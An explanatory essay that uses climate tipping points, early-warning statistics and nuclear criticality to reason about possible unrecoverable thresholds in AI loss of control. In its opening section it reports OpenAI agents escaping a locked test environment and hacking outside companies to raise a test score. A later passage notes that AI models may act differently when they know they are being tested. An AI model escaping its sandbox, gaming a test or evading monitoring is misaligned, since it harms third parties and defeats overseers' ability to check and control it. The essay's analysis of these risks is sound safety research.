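# Climate tipping points and nuclear criticality margins as models for unknown AI thresholds

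## What do tipping points and critical masses have to do with AI?

Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think there is a level of AI capability past which nobody could undo a loss of control over AI systems. Nobody has shown that this "unrecoverable threshold" exists, and those who believe in it do not know where it lies. Engineers learn how much load a cable will bear by pulling sample cables until they snap. Researchers cannot locate an unrecoverable threshold this way, because the test that found it would itself cause a permanent loss of control.

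Most losses of control are recoverable. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI paused its model training and could study what had gone wrong. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, notes that nuclear power and aviation also became safer through the reporting and investigation of incidents. Some people in the AI industry seem to count on such a lesson. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, since it would get governments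 to regulate. This hope assumes that the world will recover from the first very large failure.

People might also cross the threshold without noticing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The date of AI Takeover* defines the point of no return as the time when people lose much of their influence over the future, which could happen well before any visible takeover. It compares this to climate change, where the effects arrive long after the actions that caused them.

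Climate science and nuclear engineering both deal with thresholds that are dangerous to cross. Climate scientists try to anticipate thresholds whose location is uncertain, while nuclear engineers stay a set distance below a threshold or approach it in measured steps.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is a value of some condition beyond which a system moves to a different state, and often stays there even if the condition returns to its earlier value. In *Why some tipping points may be positive for the planet*, the climate scientist Tim Lenton (2025) gives the example of leaning back on a chair until it balances, when a small nudge makes a big difference.

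The control parameter is the slowly changing condition that pushes the system. For the Greenland ice sheet, it is temperature. Modellers of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, often use the amount of meltwater entering the ocean.

The state of the system is like the position of a ball in a valley, and the control parameter sets the valley's shape. While the valley is deep, a ball pushed up the slope soon rolls back. As the control parameter rises, the valley becomes shallower. The ball's resting place changes little, but the ball returns more slowly after each push, and climate researchers look for this slowing as a warning. At the tipping point, the valley disappears and the ball rolls into the next one.

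Suppose the control parameter now drops back to just below the tipping point. The first valley reappears, but the ball is in the second, whose sides hold it there until the control parameter falls far enough to flatten that valley too. Ice sheets work like this. Melting lowers the surface of the ice into warmer air, which speeds up the melting. If the temperature returned only to the level at which the collapse began, the ice sheet would not regrow, because snow would be falling on ground that is lower and warmer than the old ice surface.

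Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, defines a tipping point in the narrow sense as requiring two stable states that are both possible over some range of the control parameter. The transition is then irreversible in the sense that reversing it takes a definite change in the control parameter, which can be larger than the change that triggered it. This is weaker than the word "irreversible" suggests. If a loss of ice is irreversible in this sense, undoing the last bit of warming will not bring the ice back, but enough cooling might. The unrecoverable threshold for AI is a stronger notion, since past it no available action would restore control. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) treats hysteresis, the failure of a system to return by the path it took out, as sufficient for a tipping point but not necessary, so some tipping points lack even the weaker kind of irreversibility.

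The ball can also leave a valley that still exists. Lohmann describes two ways this can happen. A random shock can throw the ball over the ridge, or the ground can shift so quickly that the ball doesn't keep up with the valley. Researchers call the second rate-induced tipping. A search for one fixed critical value would miss this kind of tipping, because it depends on how fast the control parameter changes.

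### Criticality and the multiplication factor

The nuclear threshold is simpler. Atoms of certain materials, such as uranium-235 and plutonium-239, can split when a neutron hits them. Each split, or fission, releases energy and a few neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions that each fission directly causes. When k is below 1, the material is subcritical and a chain reaction dies out. When k equals 1, the reaction sustains itself, a state called criticality. When k is above 1, the material is supercritical and the reaction grows.

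Small differences in k around this value have very large effects, because each generation multiplies the number of fissions by k. If a reaction starts with 1,000 fissions and k is 0.99, the hundredth generation has about 370 fissions, and by the thousandth the reaction has died out. If k is 1.01, the hundredth generation has about 2,700 fissions and the thousandth about 21 million.

A critical mass is the amount of material that brings k to 1 in a given arrangement. Hackaday (2024) recounts a near miss in 2011 at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, where technicians placed several plutonium rods close together on a table for a photograph. A supervisor noticed and had them separated. The rods held no more plutonium on the table than in storage, but spacing, shape and surrounding materials all change k, so a limit on mass alone does not guarantee safety.

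Criticality is a poor model of irreversibility, because operators hold power reactors at k = 1 for months and shut them down by lowering k. They cannot, however, reverse the damage done if k rises too far above 1 before anyone lowers it. Physicists also know the threshold exactly. It is k = 1 for every pile of material, though they can be unsure how close a particular pile is to it. With a climate tipping point, researchers are unsure of the critical value itself. The same is true of AI thresholds, and if AI systems begin to speed up their own development, their progress might also grow the way a chain reaction does.

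### Who has compared AI to these thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the nuclear comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that adding a little more uranium moves k smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, which completely changes the outcome without involving any new physics. Smooth progress in AI therefore does not rule out an abrupt change in its results. Their main evidence that intelligence can behave this way is the human brain, which is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts. It grew by small steps, yet it enabled humans to reach the Moon. They add that nobody understands what made the difference well enough to tell how far current AI is from a similar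 change.

The brain comparison rests on a single case, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it may not apply to AI, since AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the beginning. At most, the comparison supports the possibility of a threshold in ability. The history of brains provides little evidence about whether humans could recover after AI crossed such a threshold.

In July 2026, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Axios quoted the remark in its report on *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies urged the American government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. In his full comment, which appears in a copy of the statement's signatures and comments by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), Gao ties the "critical point" to AI's ability to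 create better AI. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, signed the statement but warned against "arbitrary thresholds that fail to capture true risk".

AI research has a counterpart to the ball and valley. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes an AI system by a single number, such as how far its behaviour departs from what people intend (its misalignment). This number has a stable resting place near zero until some system parameter passes a critical value, when the resting place disappears and the number jumps. The model assumes that a critical value exists, so it is not evidence that one does.

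Other writers borrow from nuclear safety practice rather than nuclear physics. In the October 2026 opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj argues that AI companies could regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for lessons in how the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries manage risk. One proposal in the works on domestic regulation that Hatz reviewed would have developers show that certain risks stay below preset levels, as nuclear operators must. Hatz found this group of works fairly optimistic. The wider literature also lists large differences between AI and nuclear technology: AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

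### Doubts about a single threshold

AI may have no such threshold. Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis about AI catastrophe, in which one abrupt event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller, connected disruptions build up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Its example of an abrupt failure is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and the stock market lost a trillion dollars in minutes, but it gives more attention to the slow loss of human influence. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in National Geographic, expects machine intelligence to keep developing unevenly rather than cross a threshold, though he is talking about AI's capabilities, not the harm it might cause.

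A slow build-up could still pass a point of no return. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, small disruptions cross critical thresholds over time. A climate system can also have more than one tipping point. Lohmann reports that simulations of the Greenland ice sheet have produced four alternative stable states, including some in which only the northern or only the southern part has collapsed. The accumulative hypothesis allows for thresholds, but it casts doubt on the idea that people could judge how close they are to one from a single number measured on one AI system. If the danger lies in interactions among many systems and institutions, a test of the newest model may miss most of it.

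Yudkowsky and Soares think their case requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humans, whether quickly or slowly. Their case does not depend on thresholds, but thresholds matter to them because they shorten the time for a response. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another part of the supplement, named after the first nuclear reactor, they imagine a sceptic who sees no reason to stop piling up uranium while scientists disagree about where the danger begins. His opponent answers that the disagreement is a reason for more worry, because it shows how little anyone understands the pile. This is a fair reply about uranium, because in the dialogue every model of the pile already implies a critical threshold somewhere. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. People are uncertain whether an AI threshold exists as well as where it would be, and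 a method that addresses only its position does not resolve the first uncertainty.

### Five conditions for transfer

A method that works on ice or uranium depends on facts about that material. Hatz argues that even a failed comparison is useful, because we learn from it that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. We can only learn this if we know what each method requires. Five conditions cover most of these requirements.

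1. There is a control parameter that people can measure. Temperature qualifies, and so does the mass of fissile material, although the rods at Los Alamos show how a parameter that is easy to measure can leave out something important. For AI the candidates include the size of a model, the computing power used to train it and its scores on tests.

2. A theory links the control parameter to the threshold. Without one, a measurement gives a position on a scale and no distance to the danger. Lohmann calls the prediction of human-caused climate tipping a "zero-shot" problem, since researchers cannot check their methods against earlier events of the same kind, and concludes that very strong theory should come first. AI is worse placed. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) observes that safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models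 of the process they are judging, while AI companies have benchmarks.

3. The steps toward the threshold are small enough to stop between. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, by the figures that Yudkowsky and Soares give. That is more than a hundredfold increase from one model to the next. Developers can make the steps smaller by testing a model partway through training. They must also be willing to stop, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* told Axios' readers and Washington alike that competition keeps any single company from doing so alone.

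4. A signal appears before the threshold, early enough for people to act on it. The slower return of the ball in its flattening valley is a signal of this kind. In the flash crash, the fall was over before anyone could intervene, so a warning that came with the first trades would have been of little use.

5. The system does not change its behaviour because someone is watching it. An ice sheet melts no differently when a satellite passes over, and neutrons do not respond to a detector's readings. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and act accordingly. Developers may train a model until it does well on the very measure that was supposed to give warning, and rival companies or governments may speed up or slow down when they see the results. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, described part of the difficulty in the *Pacing the Frontier* comments. Researchers can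 test whether an AI behaves well, he wrote, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

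## How can a system give warning before it tips?

As its valley flattens, the ball returns more slowly after a push. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and it follows from a one-line equation. They can use the same equation to work out how to detect the slowing in a system that nobody can push, such as an ocean current.

### The simplest tipping equation

The equation is

dx/dt = m − x²

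Here x is the state of the system (the position of the ball), dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and m is the control parameter. The tipping point is at m = 0. Since m starts above zero and falls, it also measures the remaining distance to the tipping point.

The system rests where dx/dt is zero, which happens at x = √m and x = −√m. Suppose m = 1. At x = 1.1, dx/dt is 1 − 1.21 = −0.21, so x falls back toward 1. At x = 0.9, it is +0.19, so x rises toward 1. The state x = 1 is therefore stable, like the bottom of a valley. Near x = −1, any small displacement grows, so this state is like the top of a ridge, and a system that crosses it does not come back.

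As m falls, the valley floor at √m and the ridge at −√m move toward each other until they meet at m = 0. Once m is negative, dx/dt is negative everywhere, so no resting state remains. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node or fold bifurcation. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states.

To find how fast the system recovers, displace it from the valley floor by a small amount u, so that x = √m + u. Then

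du/dt = m − (√m + u)² = −2√m·u − u²

When u is small, u² is much smaller and can be dropped. This leaves du/dt = −r·u, where r = 2√m is the recovery rate. The displacement u then shrinks as exp(−rt). The recovery rate reaches zero at the threshold.

Because r is proportional to the square root of m, most of the slowing comes late. When m has fallen halfway from 1 to 0, r has fallen by only 29%. When m has fallen three quarters of the way, r has fallen by 50%.

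### Reading the recovery rate from random fluctuations

Nobody can push an ocean current and time its return, but weather constantly disturbs it. We can model these disturbances by adding random noise of strength s to the equation. Two statistics of the resulting fluctuations then depend on r.

The lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each measurement and the next, taken a time dt later. In that time, any displacement shrinks by the factor exp(−r·dt), and the new pushes are unrelated to the old ones, so the autocorrelation equals exp(−r·dt). As the recovery rate r falls toward zero, more of each old push remains at the next measurement, and the autocorrelation approaches 1.

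The variance is the average squared distance from the resting place. Per unit of time, noise adds s² to the variance and recovery removes 2r times the variance, because when a displacement shrinks at rate r, its square shrinks at rate 2r. The two balance when the variance equals s²/(2r), so the variance also rises as r falls.

With measurements one time unit apart (dt = 1), the approach to the threshold looks like this:

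| m | Recovery rate r | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 s² |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 s² |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.25 s² |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.5 s² |

The variance rises tenfold, but it only doubles over the first three quarters of the distance.

A rise in variance alone is ambiguous, because stronger noise would also produce it. The autocorrelation does not depend on the noise strength, s. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) therefore calculate r from the autocorrelation and then use the variance to work out s. This works only if successive pushes are unrelated. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) warns that if the pushes are correlated and their character changes over time, variance and autocorrelation can both rise with no tipping point near.

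### Estimating where the threshold is

Since r = 2√m, r² = 4m. The square of the recovery rate therefore falls in a straight line as the control parameter approaches the threshold, and extending that line to zero gives the threshold's position.

Suppose a researcher measures r = 2, and then r = 1 after the control parameter has moved by 0.75. r² has fallen from 4 to 1, and at that rate it will reach zero after the parameter moves another 0.25. Extending a straight line through r itself would give another 0.75, three times the true distance.

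Extrapolating r in a straight line is sometimes correct, however. Lohmann points out that simple models of the Atlantic circulation can lose stability through a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, in which the system spirals away from its resting state instead of sliding off it. The recovery rate then falls linearly. The same two measurements therefore put the threshold either 0.25 or 0.75 away, depending on which kind it is. Deciding between them requires theory or many more measurements.

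Lohmann notes that slowing also does not show which of several alternative states the system will fall into after it crosses the threshold.

### Tests in the laboratory and in a lake

The best test of the theory would use a system whose threshold the experimenters had located independently. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) did this with yeast in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell feeds partly on sugar released by its neighbours, and a very sparse population grows more slowly than a denser one. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sucrose solution; at a dilution factor of 750, for example, they moved one part in 750. Dilution acted as a death rate, and the researchers used it as their control parameter.

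*Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* describes an experiment that directly tested which yeast populations survived, starting them at many densities under eight dilution factors. At intermediate factors, dense populations settled at a stable density and sparse ones died out. The stable density and the critical density below which populations died moved closer together as dilution increased. Populations were still stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 but went extinct at 1,600, and a model fitted to the data puts the threshold at about 1,505.

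Dai and colleagues then let populations settle at fixed dilution factors and followed at least 46 replicates for five days. The fluctuations began to grow substantially at a factor of about 1,000, well short of the threshold. Closer to the threshold, their standard deviation more than doubled, and their size relative to the average density rose more than fourfold. The autocorrelation time, which corresponds to 1/r in the equation, climbed from less than two days to more than a week, with most of the increase above a factor of 1,200. Skewness, another proposed warning signal, measures how lopsided the fluctuations are and showed no consistent change.

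This is strong evidence for the mathematics, but it makes forecasting look easier than it is, because the researchers held each population at a constant distance from the threshold and could average over dozens of copies. Someone watching a single ecosystem has only one record, and conditions change while they collect it.

In an earlier laboratory experiment, Veraart and others (2012) found warning signals in cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria) under light stress. Dai and colleagues note that the experiment did not determine the tipping point directly, so its position was left to theory. Living things can also depart from the theory. *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* (Faassen, Veraart and colleagues, 2015) reports that cyanobacteria adapted to light stress and avoided extinction.

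Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, extended the test to a whole lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which held only 39 adult largemouth bass, a species that eats other fish. The researchers added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009, enough to tip the food web toward dominance by bass. The bass bred, and by late summer of 2009 there were about 1,280 young. A nearby lake with the same weather, already full of bass, served as a reference.

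Sensors in both lakes measured chlorophyll, a proxy for algae, every five minutes. In the altered lake, the variance of the daily values was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, and the recovery rate fell close to zero for several weeks in each summer. By August 2010 the two lakes were similar in chlorophyll, plankton and small fish. These warning signals appeared more than a year before the shift was complete.

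The signals appeared before the shift was complete, but the food web was already reorganising. The experiment did not examine whether removing the bass at that point would have stopped the shift. Carpenter and colleagues also describe their conditions as ideal, with slow forcing, frequent sampling and a second lake for comparison.

Physicists can repeat such a test far more often with a laser, which stays dark until the power pumped into it passes a threshold. In *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024) briefly disturbed a laser 1,000 times a second and timed how long each resulting flash of light lasted. In tests at constant pump power, the flashes lasted longest when that power was at the threshold, as theory predicts. Disturbances of one microsecond produced no response when the laser was far below the threshold. Disturbances of 2.5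 microseconds did give advance warning, because the flashes grew longer until the power reached 98% of the threshold.

The warning failed when the researchers raised the power steadily, as happens in most situations where people want a warning. The laser responded most slowly only after it had passed its threshold, and the delay grew with the speed of the rise. The theory predicts that the slowing peaks 1.6% past the threshold for the slowest of three rises and 6.4% past it for the fastest, and the measurements partly agreed. When the researchers lowered the power instead, the slowing peaked at the threshold and provided a proper warning.

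In less controlled settings the record is mixed. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that honey bee colonies collapsed without a usable warning from hive temperature. Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*, point to a bias behind some of the successes. Researchers often calibrate their methods on systems chosen because they are prone to tipping, so the methods may raise too many false alarms.

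Dylewsky and colleagues tried to improve detection by training a neural network on simulated magnets, which also change state abruptly. The network then detected coming transitions in simulations of vegetation and sea ice, which were not in its training data, usually better than any single traditional indicator. This method still relies on the system showing some sign before it changes.

### What the derivation assumes

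The mathematics of early warning signals holds when the control parameter moves slowly, the noise is small, the system smoothly approaches a threshold of the right kind, and the record is long enough to measure the change. In real systems, any of these conditions can fail.

The control parameter moves "slowly" if it changes little in the time the system takes to recover from a disturbance. That recovery time, 1/r, grows without limit as the system approaches the threshold, so however slowly the parameter moves, the system stops keeping up with it before the threshold.

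The length of the record is often the tightest limit. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen derive how long a stretch of data, T, someone needs to detect a rise in variance when the recovery rate has fallen from r₀ to r:

T > 2q² · [(r/√r₀ + r₀/√r) / (r₀ − r)]²

Here q sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. In the worked example, where r₀ = 2 at m = 1, detection takes about 160 time units of data once the system has covered half the distance to the threshold, and about 56 at m = 0.25. In both cases m has to stay roughly constant while the data accumulate. Waiting makes the signal easier to detect but leaves less time to act on it.

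Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also work through a case in which the control parameter takes 110 years to reach the threshold and the analyst uses 50-year stretches of data. The rise in variance becomes detectable about 47 years before the threshold. About 16 years before it, the signal stops being reliable because a random push is likely to tip the system within 50 years. The signal is therefore useful for about 31 of the 110 years. Autocorrelation does worse than variance, since it needs about 75 years of data at the point where variance needs 50.

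Frequent sampling helps within limits. The ecologist Alena Gsell told Resource (2017) that weekly or fortnightly lake data made it hard to find robust indicators, and she hoped daily or hourly measurements would do better. But more frequent readings cannot fully replace a longer record, because when a system recovers slowly, readings taken close together largely repeat one another.

The equation has only one variable, so it is clear what to measure. In a real system, the slowing may show up in some quantities but not others. Marconi and colleagues explain that an earlier attempt to detect it in a laser failed because the experimenters had disturbed the pump power, which has no direct effect on the light while the laser is dark. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in systems with many variables, the usual indicators may emerge only very close to the threshold, even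 when the way the system tips is unchanged. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes cases in which one system causes another to tip, and only the first gives warning.

### Tipping without a slowdown

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three kinds of tipping. Critical slowing down is a warning sign of bifurcation-induced tipping, in which the resting state itself loses stability. The signal can be absent before noise-induced or rate-induced tipping.

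A random shock can tip a system even while the control parameter stays constant. In this case, called noise-induced tipping, variance and autocorrelation show no trend before the jump, so they give no warning.

When the noise is small, the average wait for such a jump is (π/√m) · exp(8m^(3/2)/(3s²)). With s² = 0.1, the wait is more than a trillion time units at m = 1 but only about 180 at m = 0.25. A system that was practically safe can therefore become likely to tip soon while it is still well short of its threshold. Dai and colleagues saw a similar effect in the yeast experiment when they gave settled populations a one-day salt shock at dilution factors from 250 to 825, all far below the threshold. Populations at the low factors recovered, but those at the higher factors died out.

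The recovery rate indicates how vulnerable the system is to a chance event, but it cannot predict when one will happen. The ecologist Marten Scheffer, who helped develop early-warning signals, told Resource that a shift "can never be predicted" because chance plays a part in it. He and his colleagues had started calling the signals "indicators of resilience" instead.

Rate-induced tipping needs neither noise nor a vanishing valley. Suppose m stays fixed, so the valley keeps its shape, but the whole landscape slides sideways at a steady speed v. If c is its position, the equation becomes

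dx/dt = m − (x − c)²

Now measure the state relative to the moving landscape, by setting z = x − c. Since c grows at speed v, the equation for z is

dz/dt = (m − v) − z²

This is the original equation with m − v in place of m. While v is less than m, the system trails the valley floor at a constant distance and stays in the valley. If v exceeds m, the system falls further behind until the ridge passes it, even though no value of c is dangerous in itself. Ashwin and colleagues obtain this result for an equivalent equation.

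As a general rule, a system lags behind its moving resting state by a distance equal to the speed of that state divided by the system's recovery rate, at least while the system stays near it. The system tips when the lag grows too large for it to return, so a system that recovers slowly can survive only slow change. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple model of the Earth's temperature, showing its path at rates of 0.16 and 0.18, on either side of the critical rate of about 0.175 on the model's scale.

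If the speed v rises slowly, the recovery rate of the moving system, 2√(m − v), falls gradually and gives some warning, but if v jumps from well below m to above it, there is no gradual decline to detect. An observer can also measure the recovery rate correctly and misread the cause of its decline. With m = 1 and v = 0.75, the recovery rate is 1, half its value at rest, and someone looking for a fixed threshold might conclude that c was approaching a critical value. Stopping the drift would bring the recovery rate back to 2 without reversing any of the change in c.

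## How reliable have such warnings been for the real climate?

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is the best case for judging these methods outside the laboratory, because one team has used them to forecast when the AMOC will collapse and other researchers have tested that forecast closely.

In the AMOC, warm, salty surface water flows north through the Atlantic, cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Fresh water from rain and melting ice makes the surface water less dense and so less likely to sink, according to *Major Atlantic ocean current system might be approaching critical threshold* from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). A weaker circulation then brings less salt north, which weakens the sinking further. In simple models this feedback is strong enough to create a tipping point.

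Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, added fresh water to the ocean in a climate model until the circulation (AMOC) collapsed. Warning signals appeared up to 250 years before the collapse, but detecting them took about 550 years of monitoring. Instruments have monitored the real AMOC continuously only since 2004, which is far too short a time to detect such signals.

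Researchers therefore rely on "fingerprints", quantities with longer records that should vary with the circulation. The most common is the sea surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, a region of the North Atlantic that should cool relative to the rest of the ocean when the AMOC brings it less heat. Temperature datasets for the region go back to 1870.

Boers (2021), in *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, found significant signs of critical slowing down in such fingerprints, including some from outside the gyre. He also introduced a way to estimate the recovery rate while allowing for changes in the noise. Boers told PIK that he had not expected the fresh water added over the past century to produce such a response already. He did not give a date for a collapse, and said that researchers still had to work out how close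 the threshold was.

### From a warning to a date

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen took that further step. Their fingerprint was the gyre's temperature minus twice the global average sea surface temperature, to remove the effect of global warming. They doubled the average because they calculated that the gyre region warms about twice as fast. Since about 1970, both the variance and the autocorrelation of this fingerprint had been higher than natural fluctuations would explain.

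They did not need to know what the control parameter was. They assumed it had been constant until some year, for which 1924 fitted best, and had then moved toward the tipping point at a constant rate. Extending the trend from 55-year stretches of data put the tipping point in 2057. They also fitted the tipping equation to the whole record at once, choosing the values that made the observed temperatures most probable, and got 2065. To measure the uncertainty, they simulated 1,000 records from the fitted equation and estimated a date from each, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

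The interval has changed twice. The preprint by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave 2034 to 2128, and the journal article at first gave 2025 to 2095. Their *Author Correction* (2025) then fixed a coding error that had shifted the estimate by eight years. These changes are modest, but the simulated records all come from the fitted equation, so the interval only shows how far chance could move the date if that equation were right. The Ditlevsens acknowledge that the true uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are at work.

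### How far the date moves

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the dating methods on a system that cannot tip. They simulated 10,000 records of a system with only one stable state, adding a downward trend and noise that became more correlated over time. The Ditlevsens' second method produced a tipping date for every record. Extrapolating the autocorrelation produced one for about three quarters of the records, and extrapolating Boers's recovery rate did so for about half. Chance would also give a date for half, since an estimate with no real trend drifts toward the threshold half the time. A significance test would have rejected most of those trends, but the extrapolation does not include one.

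The choice of data matters as much. Ships took few ocean temperature measurements in the early part of the record, and the teams that compile temperature datasets fill the gaps in different ways. HadISST, the dataset the Ditlevsens used, pulls poorly sampled areas toward the average. This suppresses early variability, so the variance rises partly because the number of measurements increases. When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method to the same fingerprint, the estimated tipping date moved from this century with HadISST to the 3000s with the ERSSTv5 dataset. Other fingerprints pushed it beyond the year 4700. A third dataset, HadCRUT5, has 200 versions that represent measurement uncertainty, and for one fingerprint almost a quarter of them gave no tipping date.

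There are also physical reasons for doubt. The fitted equation implies that the effect of a disturbance on the AMOC fades within about four months, while in climate models the AMOC's strongest fluctuations last between 5 and 100 years. With this method, one of these slow natural swings could look like an approach to tipping. Ben-Yami and colleagues also cite a test on a simulated AMOC that did tip, in which most 150-year stretches of data did not give an accurate tipping date.

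The Ditlevsens' equation is quadratic, like the one in the previous section, and contains a tipping point whatever values the data give it. Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) ran the most damaging test of it in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*. They changed one term to make the equation cubic, so that it could either tip or shift smoothly. The cubic version fitted the observed record at least as well, and its best fit was a smooth weakening with no tipping point. They then simulated 1,000 records from this fit and applied the Ditlevsens' method to them. The estimated dates clustered around the middle of this century, so the method would be expected to give a mid-century date even if no tipping point lay ahead.

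Several of these changes can be compared directly:

| Analysis | Estimated tipping date |
|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, main result | 2065 (95% interval 2037–2109) |
| Global average subtracted once, not twice | 2123 (2075–2288) |
| Without a penalty that steers one parameter away from small values | 95% interval 2042–5108 |
| Bayesian version with a weaker assumption about that parameter | 2122 (2055–2512) |
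| Sea temperatures from ERSSTv5 | 3000s |
| Cubic equation | No tipping |

Morr and colleagues also tested whether the 95% intervals contain the true date in at least 95% of repeated trials, as they should. For simulated systems due to tip in the year 3924, the original procedure almost never produced an interval that contained the true date, and an improved version did so 45% of the time. The procedure does much better near the values that the Ditlevsens estimated. But when the true date was 2174, about 15% of the intervals ended no later than the published one, which ends in 2109. Morr and colleagues object to putting a date on an AMOC collapse, but they do not deny that the AMOC could collapse or that it may already have lost stability.

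### Signals from physics, and the latest findings

An indicator tied to the mechanism of collapse might be harder for other processes to mimic. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse in a complex climate model and found that the usual statistical signals depended on which period they analysed. They proposed monitoring the fresh water that the AMOC carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic. If the circulation carries fresh water out of the Atlantic, weakening leaves more of it behind, which weakens the circulation further. In their simulation, this transport reached a minimum before the collapse, and reconstructions of the present ocean suggest that the real AMOC is also heading toward collapse.

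This indicator does not provide a date either. A single simulated collapse also cannot show how often the same signal would appear under similar conditions without a collapse. The same limit applies to a newer signal, reported in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026). In a detailed ocean simulation, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellite measurements show a northward trend since 1993, which van Westen and Dijkstra regard as indirect evidence that the AMOC is weakening.

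Climate scientists still disagree about whether the AMOC is likely to collapse completely. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) simulated extreme greenhouse warming or extreme amounts of fresh water in 34 climate models. The AMOC weakened but never collapsed completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing up deep water, and water has to sink somewhere to replace it. In their *Author Correction*, they define a collapse as a flow of less than 6 million cubic metres a second and judge one unlikely this century.

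However, the models may be too stable. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) finds a loss of stability in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in both observations and models. The models match the observed signal only when warming exceeds the Paris Agreement goal, which suggests the real AMOC is losing stability sooner than in the models. Lohmann notes that in some current models the AMOC collapses within two centuries as carbon dioxide rises, though it is unclear whether these collapses are true tipping or a long but temporary response.

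There is more evidence that the AMOC is weakening than that it will collapse. RealClimate (2025), a blog by climate scientists, defends a disputed estimate that the AMOC has weakened by 15% since the late 19th century. A study described in climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) found that models projecting larger declines match observations better. The study projects that the AMOC will weaken to around half its strength by 2100 under currently expected emissions.

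### What else raises variance and autocorrelation

A system can slow down without any tipping point ahead. In *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) gradually added fresh water to two versions of a simple AMOC model. The circulation tipped in the version with a strong salt feedback and declined smoothly and reversibly in the version with a weak one. Variance, autocorrelation and a measure of the recovery rate all gave significant warnings in both versions.

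Other false signals come from the way people collect and process data. If the number of measurements grows over time and analysts interpolate between them, the variance can rise while the autocorrelation falls. If analysts average a growing number of records together, the variance can fall while the autocorrelation rises. Requiring both statistics to rise would catch these two errors but not others. Ice cores, for example, record melting only when the temperature passes the melting point. When Rietkerk and colleagues simulated an instrument with this kind of cut-off, a simple warming trend raised all three indicators. Boers and another researcher had earlier used melt records from ice cores to argue that part of the Greenland ice sheet was close to tipping.

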